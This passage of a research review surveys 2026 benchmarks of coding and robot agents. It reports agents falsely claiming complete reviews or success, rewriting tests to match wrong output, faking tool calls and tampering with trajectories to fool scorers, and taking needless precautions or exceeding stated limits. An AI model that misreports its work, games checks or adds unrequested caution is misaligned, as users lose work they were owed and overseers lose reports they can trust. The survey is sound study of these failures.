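The agents probably missed defects because they read less, not because they made a false claim. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects (76.8%), partly because many of them were proof reviews, where defects are harder to spot. Admitting a gap doesn't help an agent find more defects, but it does warn the user that some may remain.

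An agent can also read a file without checking it. In another test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected instead of the one in the file.

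### Does delegation help?

An agent that can't get through 519 files alone might split them among subagents. To test this, Smyth and colleagues ran three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models another 1,200 times, requiring delegation in half the runs and forbidding it in the rest.

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
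| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Even so, it helped users overall, since misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 in 600 runs because far more reviews were complete. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose because reports that admitted the review was incomplete fell even faster, from 66 to 12.

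Sonnet 5 was the exception, with 45 misleading reports without delegation and 48 with it. The result for Opus 5 is hard to interpret because the model left only six reviews incomplete when it had to delegate.

Some of these false reports may reflect a failure to check a subagent's work rather than an overclaim in the strict sense. The benchmark combines the files read by all the agents, but the main agent may see only a subagent's summary. If a subagent falsely reports that it read all its files, the main agent can repeat the claim without having any record that contradicts it.

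The runs without delegation also show how much the results depend on the prompt. Opus 5 left 61 of 100 reviews incomplete in the main experiment, where it never delegated, but only 28 when the prompt told it to do "all of the work yourself". That wording may have encouraged it to read more. Opus 5 also had a lower misleading rate than Sonnet 5 in the main experiment (59% and 83%), but a higher one in the runs without delegation (75% and 61%). The data therefore don't show that Opus 5 is reliably the more honest of the two.

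### Success claims on robot tasks

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if they have succeeded, whereas OverclaimBench tests whether they report their actions accurately. CodeActionBench has 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as hanging a mug on a rack or stacking three bowls. The agent writes code to move the robot and sees camera images and sensor readings. When it finishes, it calls a "done" tool and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program then checks the outcome.

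Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. They ran GPT-6 Astra only in Codex, but Claude Opus 5 both in Claude Code and in a reference harness they built.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts (of 75) | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
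| Failed, and the agent reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, but the agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

The harness affected whether Opus 5 finished in time but apparently not how well it judged its own work. Among failed attempts where it reported an outcome, Opus 5 falsely claimed success 48% of the time in both Claude Code (11 of 23) and the reference harness (13 of 27). As a share of all failed attempts, false claims were less common in Claude Code (27%, versus 34%) because more attempts there reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time before Opus 5 reported an outcome.

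Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of 17 such attempts, or 18%. The gap between Astra and Opus is large, but 17 attempts are too few to measure it precisely. When Astra claimed success, the claim was wrong 5% of the time, compared with 27% for Opus in either harness. This difference is partly because Astra succeeded more often.

Lyu and colleagues call a false success claim an overclaim, but it may be an honest mistake. For example, a mug that is slightly out of place can look as if it is on the rack. Astra's advantage may therefore come from better vision rather than more careful reporting. That advantage doesn't extend to the whole GPT family, since 9 of the 21 claims GPT-5.6 Sol made in the reference harness were false claims of success.

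Several models so rarely said whether they had succeeded that their results are almost uninformative. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim of success, but it gave no verdict in 70 of its 75 attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 37 verdicts, and 19 of them were false claims of success.

Success claims can be checked more directly in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, because a database records what the agent changed. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that 75.8% of AppWorld failures by agents that explicitly signal completion came with a false claim of success. Rates varied greatly between models, from 13% to 89% within each benchmark the paper covered.

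### Reports in everyday programming

False reports also occur in normal use, though benchmarks designed to provoke them can't show how often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). In OverclaimBench, 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. The two studies count different things, since Yang and colleagues include faulty technical explanations and leave out gaps that an agent fails to mention.

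The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, without testing whether the code worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

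Dealing with a false claim that the user noticed took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. These figures exclude false claims that users missed, which may do more damage.

### What the developers report

Developers have begun to track false reports of completed work themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic includes scores for "false completion claims" in its system cards for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 (system cards are the safety reports that accompany new models). In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

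These disclosures confirm that the behaviour occurs outside academic tests, but they don't show which family is more reliable. The developers would have to use the same tasks, harness and definition of a false claim to allow that comparison.

In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows standing instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Nobody asked the agents in OverclaimBench to lie, so a model could improve on one measure without improving on the other.

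### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to appear successful, an idea they take from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. After models learn from text, they go through further training, which reinforces whatever a grader scores well. If the grader can't tell whether the agent did the work, a convincing report may score as high as real work.

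Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that looks complete, 0.6 to one that admits a gap, and 0 to one it catches making a false claim. If it catches false claims with probability q, falsely claiming completion earns 1 − q points on average, which is more than admitting the gap earns whenever q is below 0.4. A grader that reads only the final report will catch very few false claims, so a model trained on its scores will learn to hide gaps. Most factual benchmarks create a similar incentive to guess.

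False claims of completion could also arise when the grader is hard to fool. If the training tasks are short enough that the model always finishes them, its claims of completion are always true during training. The model may then learn to claim completion whether or not it has finished, and the false claims would appear only on longer tasks, such as one involving a folder of 519 files.

The best direct evidence concerns an older model, o3. Smyth and colleagues report that its developer, OpenAI, attributed the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the results of tool calls. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

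Some graders are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a fixed persuasive answer, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons. Graders that reject such an answer may still accept a detailed report of partly finished work.

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The rest of their training may still have rewarded apparent success, or the models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible but not that they had left a possible one unfinished.

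The evidence on task difficulty is also mixed. If models claim success because doing the work takes a lot of effort, false claims should be more common on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by the research organisation METR that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. But Advani found more false success claims on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. Carelessness would explain that result at least as well as avoidance of effort.

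Another possible cause is that agents lose track of what they have read during a long run. That could explain a report that overlooks three files out of 221, but not Sonnet 5's claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one. Agents also falsely claimed a complete review about as often when they had read under 10% of the material as when they had read almost all of it.

The training explanation is therefore plausible and has good support for o3, but OverclaimBench doesn't test it. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. The first copy's grader would read only the final report, while the second's would compare the report with the trajectory. If the explanation is right, the first copy should make more false claims. Researchers would also need to know how each developer's graders work before using the explanation to account for why Opus 5 admitted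 41% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6 Luna admitted 4%.

Giving graders access to trajectories may not be enough, because agents can falsify those too. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they expected a scorer to inspect their trajectories and tested ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

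## When does checking become excessive?

The agents in OverclaimBench often checked too little, but an agent can also check too much. The billing agent would be checking too much if it reran a test suite that had just passed or asked the user to confirm that prices should round to the cent.

### A stopping rule

Let p be the chance that the work contains an error, d the chance that a check catches it, r the chance that the agent then fixes it, and L the loss if the error stays. The check costs c, and h is the expected harm from the agent changing work that was already correct. The agent should check again while

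p × d × r × L > c + h

The table uses invented numbers, with r = 0.8, L = 10 and c = 0.5. For simplicity, h is zero.

| Check | p | d | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.44 | Check |
| Same kind of check again | 0.156 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Stop |
| Different kind of check instead | 0.156 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Check |

The first check finds and fixes 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of errors, so the chance of an error falls from 0.30 to 0.156. Repeating the same check would reduce the expected loss from errors by 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 lost by running it. A different kind of check would still be worth making if it were as good at catching the remaining errors as the first check was at catching the original ones.

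If the loss were 100 instead of 10, repeating the first check would save about 2.5 and be worthwhile. If h were 1, even the first check would not be worthwhile, because 1.44 is less than 1.5. An agent rarely knows these numbers during a run, but a developer can estimate them from many runs.

### Why the second check is worth less

A second check of the same kind tends to miss what the first one missed. Rerunning a test on unchanged code normally gives the same result and adds nothing. An agent that misread a line once will probably misread it again. The main exception is a test whose result varies by chance, where a few repeats add information.

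Checks that an agent designs itself can have this problem from the start. Suppose the billing agent wrongly believes that 2.675 should round to 2.67 and writes a test that requires 2.67. The test passes, but the price is wrong. The user's own test is an external check, meaning that its criterion comes from outside the agent. It requires 2.68 whatever the agent believes. An external check can also be incomplete, but its gaps are less likely to match the agent's mistakes.

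*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) documents such failures in code for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures deform. In 71 cases (28.5%), the agent's code and its reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. In another 30 (12.0%), the agent changed the test or reinterpreted its result instead of fixing the code. Kimi K3, for example, replaced a correct expected stress value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In 15 cases (6.0%), the agent edited the code after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked, when one more run would have been sensible. The analysis leaves out successful submissions, so it shows how self-made checks fail but not how often.

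### Asking for a check and supplying one

Telling an agent to verify its work may do little. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, and access to a specialist model for each task that other researchers had published. In the main experiment of 8,640 runs, they varied the model size (using three sizes of Qwen3.5), the time limit, the use of reasoning, the information about the task and the instruction to verify. That instruction ranged from none to an order not to submit without convincing verification.

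The instruction had the smallest effect on scores of the five factors. The gap between its best and worst settings was about a tenth of the typical spread between repeated runs, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 times that spread for task information.

The researchers then gave two models, Qwen3.5-122B and StepFun's Step-3.7-Flash, an "oracle" tool that scored their current answer against the correct one. Both models scored higher on every task. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than its model alone, and 1 means it matched the specialist.

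| Model | Score without oracle | Score with oracle | Cost per run without | Cost per run with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.82 | 0.92 | $0.25 | $0.36 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.87 | 0.89 | $0.13 | $0.18 |

The tool also changed how these two models checked. Without it, the strongest instruction raised the share of runs that checked the answer against a reference only from 19% to 22%, and in about three-quarters of runs the agent checked only the format. With the tool, checking against a reference roughly tripled, although using the tool itself accounts for part of that increase. The instruction's weak effect fits Song and colleagues' finding that telling Gemma to test its drafts with code barely changed what it did.

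The table leaves out the fourth task, an astronomy quiz, where the agents did better without the specialist. The Qwen models alone scored about 97%, but nearly all the agents in the main experiment used the specialist, which scores 67%. The oracle raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy only from 70.7% to 72.5%. An agent that called the tool could see that many of its answers were wrong (a high d in the stopping rule), but it seldom fixed them by answering the questions itself (a low r).

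These gains are probably close to an upper limit, because few users can supply an answer key and a test suite is a weaker external check. There is also little evidence on the leading families. Wiedmann and colleagues tried the instruction on Claude Sonnet 5, where it again had the smallest average effect, but they did not give that model the oracle, and they tested no GPT, Gemini or Grok model. The instruction did not rank last for every model. For Qwen3.5-122B, it tied for second in one comparison of four settings.

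### Recognising a finished task

A stopping rule helps only if the agent can tell what state its work is in. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Done, But Not Sure*, using simulated homes and tasks such as turning on a lamp. The agent sees one camera image per step, gets no message that an action succeeded, and must end the run by reporting the outcome. The researchers recorded whether the agent reached the goal and, separately, whether it both reached the goal and reported it correctly.

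ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open-weight InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal at nearly the same rate, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. But Doubao both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1% of runs, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL never reported in 201 of the 399 runs, out of 1,000, in which it reached the goal. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were navigation commands, so it seems to have been drifting rather than checking.

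Other models reported too early. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its runs with a report that contradicted the true state, and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did so in 69.9% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 24.6%, and it reported correctly in nearly all the runs where it reached the goal. Across the ten models in the main comparison, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress.

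Chen and colleagues also told the agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4 then took more steps, and its rate of false reports fell by 23 points. But the share of runs in which it never reported rose by 8.5 points, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. An agent that takes more steps before reporting isn't necessarily better at recognising when it has finished.

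### Which models take needless precautions?

Complaints about overcautious models came before most of the measurements. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained on X about needless error-handling code, writing that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions". This was one user's impression, and he didn't single out any model family. That year, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, by Xingyu Chen and colleagues, studied "overthinking" in the form of long reasoning about easy problems. Cuadron and colleagues studied agents that reasoned when they should have acted, and Bouzenia and Pradel found agents rerunning the same test on unchanged code.

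*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement of excessive checking in current models. It uses 200 pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical, except that one includes a fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, for example that an automated system will run the full test suite anyway. The table shows how often agents took the precaution despite having this fact. The third column covers limits such as how many times to run a test. The last column covers decisions the user had already made, where an agent might ask for confirmation again or back up something the user wanted deleted.

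| Model | Any needless precaution | Exceeded a stated limit | Reopened a settled decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 56.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 35.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.7% | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.0% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.2% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 25.3% | 7.3% |
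| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 18.0% | 15.3% |

On average, the Claude models took more needless precautions than the GPT models (27.4% and 21.0%), but Opus 5 accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the Claude average is 17.0%, so the results support a claim about Opus 5 but not about Claude in general. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, so the harness may also affect the family averages, but it can't explain why Opus 5 did so much worse than the other Claude models. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models tested, though it agreed with human labels in 96.5% of 200 cases.

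The extra precautions made the work less acceptable to developers, which test results don't show. The agent still completed the task in 92.7% of the runs that contained one. Twenty developers rated a sample of successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. They gave runs with a needless precaution an average of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the others. They would have accepted the work unchanged 38% of the time when it included a needless precaution and 78% of the time when it didn't.

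### What happens when nobody sets a limit?

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares five authors with the previous study, tested four newer models in one simple harness, so the harness can't explain differences between them. Each model ran 48 tasks in two versions. One version specified how much checking to do, such as running a named test once, and the other left this to the agent. A rule-based program then counted the runs with more checking than the task required.

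| Model | Limit stated | No limit stated | Of these: ran the full test suite | Of these: other extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 49.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 51.1% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 54.7% | 43.2% |

Stating a limit nearly eliminated extra checks in three of the four models. But in *ParanoiaEval*, Opus 5 exceeded stated limits in more than half its runs. Opus 5.5 is a newer model in a different harness, which may explain the difference, but the wording of the limits may matter too. *ParanoiaEval* states each limit as a fact and leaves the agent to infer what to do, so a direct instruction may work better.

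The figures without a limit are harder to interpret because running the full suite counts as excessive here. In the billing example, the full suite exposed the broken checkout, and an agent that has just edited shared code may have good reason to run it. The last column is better evidence of waste because it consists mostly of repeated runs and extra checks, and the models differ most there. On the Python tasks that involved an edit, the total rate was 9.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 23.1% for Opus 5.5, 44.2% for GLM-5.3 and 94.2% for DeepSeek.

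On these tasks, the extra checks brought no visible benefit. Runs with them succeeded 98.8% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and runs without them always succeeded. When the same model completed the same task both ways, the run with extra checks typically took 1.46 times as long. The checks could also do the kind of harm that h represents. In some runs, a small Qwen model repeatedly ran the full test suite, which led it to rewrite the test configuration, and the task failed.

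### Repeated tests and repeated reading

Agents sometimes repeat tests for reasons other than caution. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ran the same test more than once without changing their fix in between. This happened on 49.7% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and on 83.0% with MiniMax-M3 in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler harness. Often the agent didn't know how to run the project's tests, or the output was cut off. One agent ran a test eight times and got the same module error each time. Other agents were stuck and kept returning to the same diagnosis.

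Repeated tests made up at most 5.4% of the cost of a task. Rereading code was more expensive, at 5.0% to 11.4%. The harness had a large effect on both. Repeating tests, rereading code and rewriting nearly identical scripts together made up 6.9% of Sonnet 4.6's costs in Claude Code and 21.2% in Mini-SWE-Agent. Claude Code reports the result of each edit in detail, so the agent has less need to read the file again.

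In Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 used roughly 1.5 million tokens per solved task, Qwen3.5 Plus roughly 2.5 million and MiniMax-M3 roughly 4.2 million, calculated from the study's figures. These totals don't separate checking from other work. High token use is also a poor guide to quality, since it had almost no correlation with score in AcademiClaw.

Hu and colleagues gave the agents seven general rules, including one to rerun a test only after a code change or new evidence. With these rules, Sonnet 4.6 cost 42% less in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated 39% fewer tests, with no loss of accuracy. In Claude Code, the cost fell by 14% and the success rate by 1.5 points. On a harder set of tasks, repeated tests in Claude Code rose by 46%, although the cost hardly changed. The rules also covered rereading and script-writing, so fewer repeated tests explain only part of the savings.

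None of these three programming studies includes a Gemini or Grok model. Their evidence on GPT and Claude supports conclusions about particular versions, such as that Opus 5 takes needless precautions, but it isn't enough to rank the families.

### Does higher effort mean more checking?

A higher reasoning effort setting could make an agent check more often, choose better checks, or do neither. Counting actions, as Badertdinov and Golubev did, doesn't show which of these happens, because searches and edits count as actions too. *ParanoiaEval* ran each model in a single configuration, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5 would take fewer precautions at lower effort.

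Reasoning can be wasteful even when the agent runs no further tests. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes redundant verification, where an agent confirms a settled fact again without new evidence, from reasoning that continues after the last edit and a fully passing test. An evaluator who counts only tool calls would miss this continued reasoning.

Time limits provide indirect evidence. When Wiedmann and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 20 minutes, the average score rose slightly for the largest Qwen model and fell for the smallest, partly because weaker attempts had time to finish. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than any other setting. Extra time seems to help mainly when the agent can use it well, and the same may be true of extra effort. A direct test would run one model in one harness at each effort setting, then count the checks it made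 without a new edit and the errors those checks caught.

### Why training leaves extra checks in place

Developers often train coding agents by rewarding finished tasks. Luo, Liu and colleagues point out that this gives a model no reason to stop checking. Once the required test has passed, submitting the work and running the test again both lead to success, so they earn the same reward. The researchers call such a moment a silent fork.

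They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on pairs of actions at these moments, teaching it to prefer the action that did only what the task still required. On unfamiliar projects with no stated limit, the share of runs with extra checks fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run time fell from 143 to 90 seconds. The model ran the full suite about as often as before, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer repeated runs and fewer other extra checks.

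An earlier round of training only discouraged extra checks, and the model began to skip checks that the task required, in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of tasks. On tasks like those in its training, the share it completed as instructed fell from 99% to 70%. When the researchers added examples that taught it to run a required test before submitting, it stopped skipping tests and that share returned to 99%.

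## How closely do models follow instructions?

An agent that skips a test the user told it to run has failed to follow an instruction, even if its code works. A model can follow some kinds of instructions reliably and others poorly. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scores well below GPT and Gemini models on a benchmark of precise wording and format, but above them on two benchmarks of the working rules that programmers give their agents.

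### The parts of instruction following

The table gives a checkable example of each part, using the shop's billing program.

| Part | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Return the price list as JSON, a standard data format | Load the output with a program that reads JSON |
| Content | Mention the shipping-fee bug in the release note | Read the note and answer yes or no |
| Many constraints at once | Write the note in French, in under 100 words, with the date first and no exclamation marks | Check each constraint, then whether all four hold |
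| Constraints that last | Give every price in euros from now on | Look at the currency eight replies later |
| Standing project rules | A file in the project requires a comment above every new function | Search the new functions for comments |
| Limits on what may be touched | Do not edit the test file | Compare the file before and after the run |
| Priority | The shop's standing instructions forbid giving out customer addresses, and a user asks for one | Search the reply for an address |

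Instructions can come from the company that runs the service, the developer who built the product and the user. When they conflict, the agent is supposed to follow the higher-level one, so it should withhold the address.

A constraint can also apply to only part of the work. If the user wants bullet points only in the second half of the note, an agent that uses them throughout has applied the right format too broadly. *LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with such constraints because several earlier benchmarks, including the widely used IFBench, apply each constraint to the whole response.

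Models follow some kinds of instruction more reliably than others. In *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked on 100 software projects, each built up over about seven turns, with an average of 13 constraints in force per turn. The agents nearly always saved files in the right place and with the right character encoding. They did much worse on exact quantities, on naming conventions that had to hold across the whole project, and on doing several steps in a required order. Models that complete a similar number of tasks can also differ in how well they stay within limits. In AcademiClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about as many tasks as GPT-5.4 but had less than half its boundary score.

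### How tests score instructions

A program can check whether a response meets constraints such as a word count, required keywords or valid JSON. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has about 540 prompts that use 25 types of these constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFEval's two usual measures. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints a model meets, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it meets all of them. For example, a release note that meets three of its four constraints scores 75% for instruction-level accuracy and 0% for prompt-level accuracy.

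IFBench works the same way but has 58 less familiar types of constraint, such as making every sentence the same length. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced it, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and did not generalize to new ones. The paper also acknowledges that its constraints can look contrived, because many real user requests have no simple check.

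Researchers use judge models for those, and the judges' accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* tests models in conversations of several turns. For each conversation, a person writes a yes-or-no question that the judge can answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when given these questions, and 36% of the time when given only the raw conversation.

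Rules about how an agent works are harder to judge. Wen and colleagues let their judge open and run the finished project, and it agreed with people on 92% of a sample of constraints. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) report much weaker agreement for rules given to coding agents. GPT-5.2 was involved in about 87% of their verdicts. An earlier version of their judging setup agreed with people 69% of the time, and when they swapped the judge, the original and its replacement agreed on 62% of 116 verdicts, not much better than chance. A gap of two or three points between models on such a test therefore tells us very little about which one follows the rules better.

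### Small lapses add up

If an agent follows each instruction with probability p, and lapses are independent, it follows all n instructions with probability pⁿ. An agent that follows each instruction 98% of the time would follow all 20 instructions in a task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

| Chance per instruction | All of 5 | All of 13 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 88% | 82% |
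| 98% | 90% | 77% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 51% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 5% | 1% |

Current agents are near the bottom row. The best model that Wen and colleagues tested, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of its constraints but met all of them in only 12.7% of turns. This is about twice the rate the formula gives for 13 constraints, because lapses cluster in difficult turns rather than occurring independently, so more of the easy turns have none.

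All the models in the next table ran in Claude Code. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Constraints met, turns 1–2 | Constraints met, turns 9–10 | Constraints met, average | Turns with all constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6 | 67.7 | 74.7 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 7.8 |
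| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 73.3 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 1.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro starts within a point of Opus 4.6 and ends 18 points behind. Gemini met every constraint in 28% of the first two turns, more than any other model, but in none after the sixth. Someone who tested both models only on short jobs would conclude that they follow instructions equally well.

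GLM-5.2's narrow lead over Opus 4.6 warrants some caution because several of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which develops GLM. The study includes no GPT or Grok model.

The decline over turns may partly reflect the project's growth, since a naming rule has to hold across more files by the ninth turn. Two of the study's other results suggest that agents also lose track of what the user currently wants. Constraints in the project's standing file held up better over time than those in the user's messages, and agents had more trouble when the user replaced an earlier constraint than when the user added a new one. If the shop first asks for prices in euros and later switches to dollars, the old instruction stays in the agent's context and can still influence it.

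Models show the same weakness in ordinary conversation. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) found that models did worst at revising earlier versions of a text over several turns. The average score on this task was about 38.5%, and the best model scored 57.5%.

### Rules the agent would have followed anyway

An agent that comments every new function may be following the project's rule, or it may do so by default. Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules, and scored every rule that had a chance to apply. To identify default behavior, they also ran tasks on nine models with the relevant rule left out, and mostly relied on existing labels where this gave no usable evidence. They then calculated each model's accuracy on the rules that went against the usual default.

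All 12 models did worse on these rules. Their accuracy on them averaged 5.8 points below their overall accuracy. That understates the difference, because about half the verdicts in the overall figure came from these rules. The gap between these rules and the others is roughly 12 points. It also appears when programs rather than a judge model made the verdicts, so the unreliable judge can't be the whole cause.

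The correction changes some comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 led Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points overall (85.9% to 82.5%) but by only 0.1 points on rules that went against the default, so much of its lead came from rules that matched what models tend to do anyway. A team with unusual conventions will see more lapses than a team with common ones.

In about 77% of the failures, the agent didn't do something it should have done. This share is high mostly because the tasks contained more requirements than prohibitions. Agents broke the two kinds of rule at similar rates, 24% for requirements and 21% for prohibitions.

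### What IFBench and MultiChallenge show by family

The table combines the most recent scores for each family, in percent.

| Family | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Grok 4.3: 83.3; Grok 4.20: 82.9 | – |
| MiniMax | M3: 82.9 | – |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 77.1 | 4 Argon: 78.7; 3.1 Pro: 71.4 |
| GPT | GPT-5.5: 75.9; GPT-5.4: 73.9 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 82.0; GPT-5.4 Pro: 69.2 |
| Claude | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5: 54.3 to 58.6 | Opus 4.5: 59.0 |
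| Muse | – | Muse Spark: 75.5 |
| Kimi | – | K2.5: 61.4 |
| DeepSeek | – | V3.1: 46.1 |
| Qwen | – | Qwen3-235B: 41.2 |

The IFBench scores for Grok and MiniMax come from Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, and the others come from a May 2026 article by Ai2, the research institute that created the test. The scores cluster unusually strongly by model family. Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' general index at the time, but scored at least 15 points lower than either on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers focus most of their later training on coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following. This would explain why IFBench scores don't track general ability, but not why Grok in particular does well.

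Progress on IFBench has stalled, although about one answer in six still fails. The best score has risen by only 0.4 points since May, and the top three models are within half a point of each other. No GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 model is in the top three, either because these models score lower or because the firm hasn't tested them.

Scores on MultiChallenge have risen faster. In March, when the top score was 65.7, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66 might be a soft ceiling for current methods. GPT-6.1 Sol has since reached 82.0, according to Scale Labs. The margin of error is about 4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 5 for Gemini 4 Argon, so their order is uncertain.

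MultiChallenge tests instruction following, but also whether a model remembers facts about the user and stays consistent with its own earlier replies. It includes only conversations that at least three of six models from 2024 failed. This selection lowers the scores of those six models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gupta and Siegel found that Gemini had improved most since then and Claude least. Claude's recent scores are also erratic. Opus 4.6 scored 56.0 with thinking off and 37.2 with thinking at maximum, a drop so large that it may come from a fault in the test run.

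### When the goal is met but the instructions are ignored

In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) scored agents separately on reaching a task's goal and on following a skill's conventions. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, which an agent can load when it needs them. The team generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 public skills. Each task had two hidden 100-point scoring guides, one for each measure, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied both.

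Every agent did the tasks with and without the skill. Even without it, agents followed about half the conventions. To correct for this, the last column of the table divides the points an agent gained from the skill by the points it could have gained.

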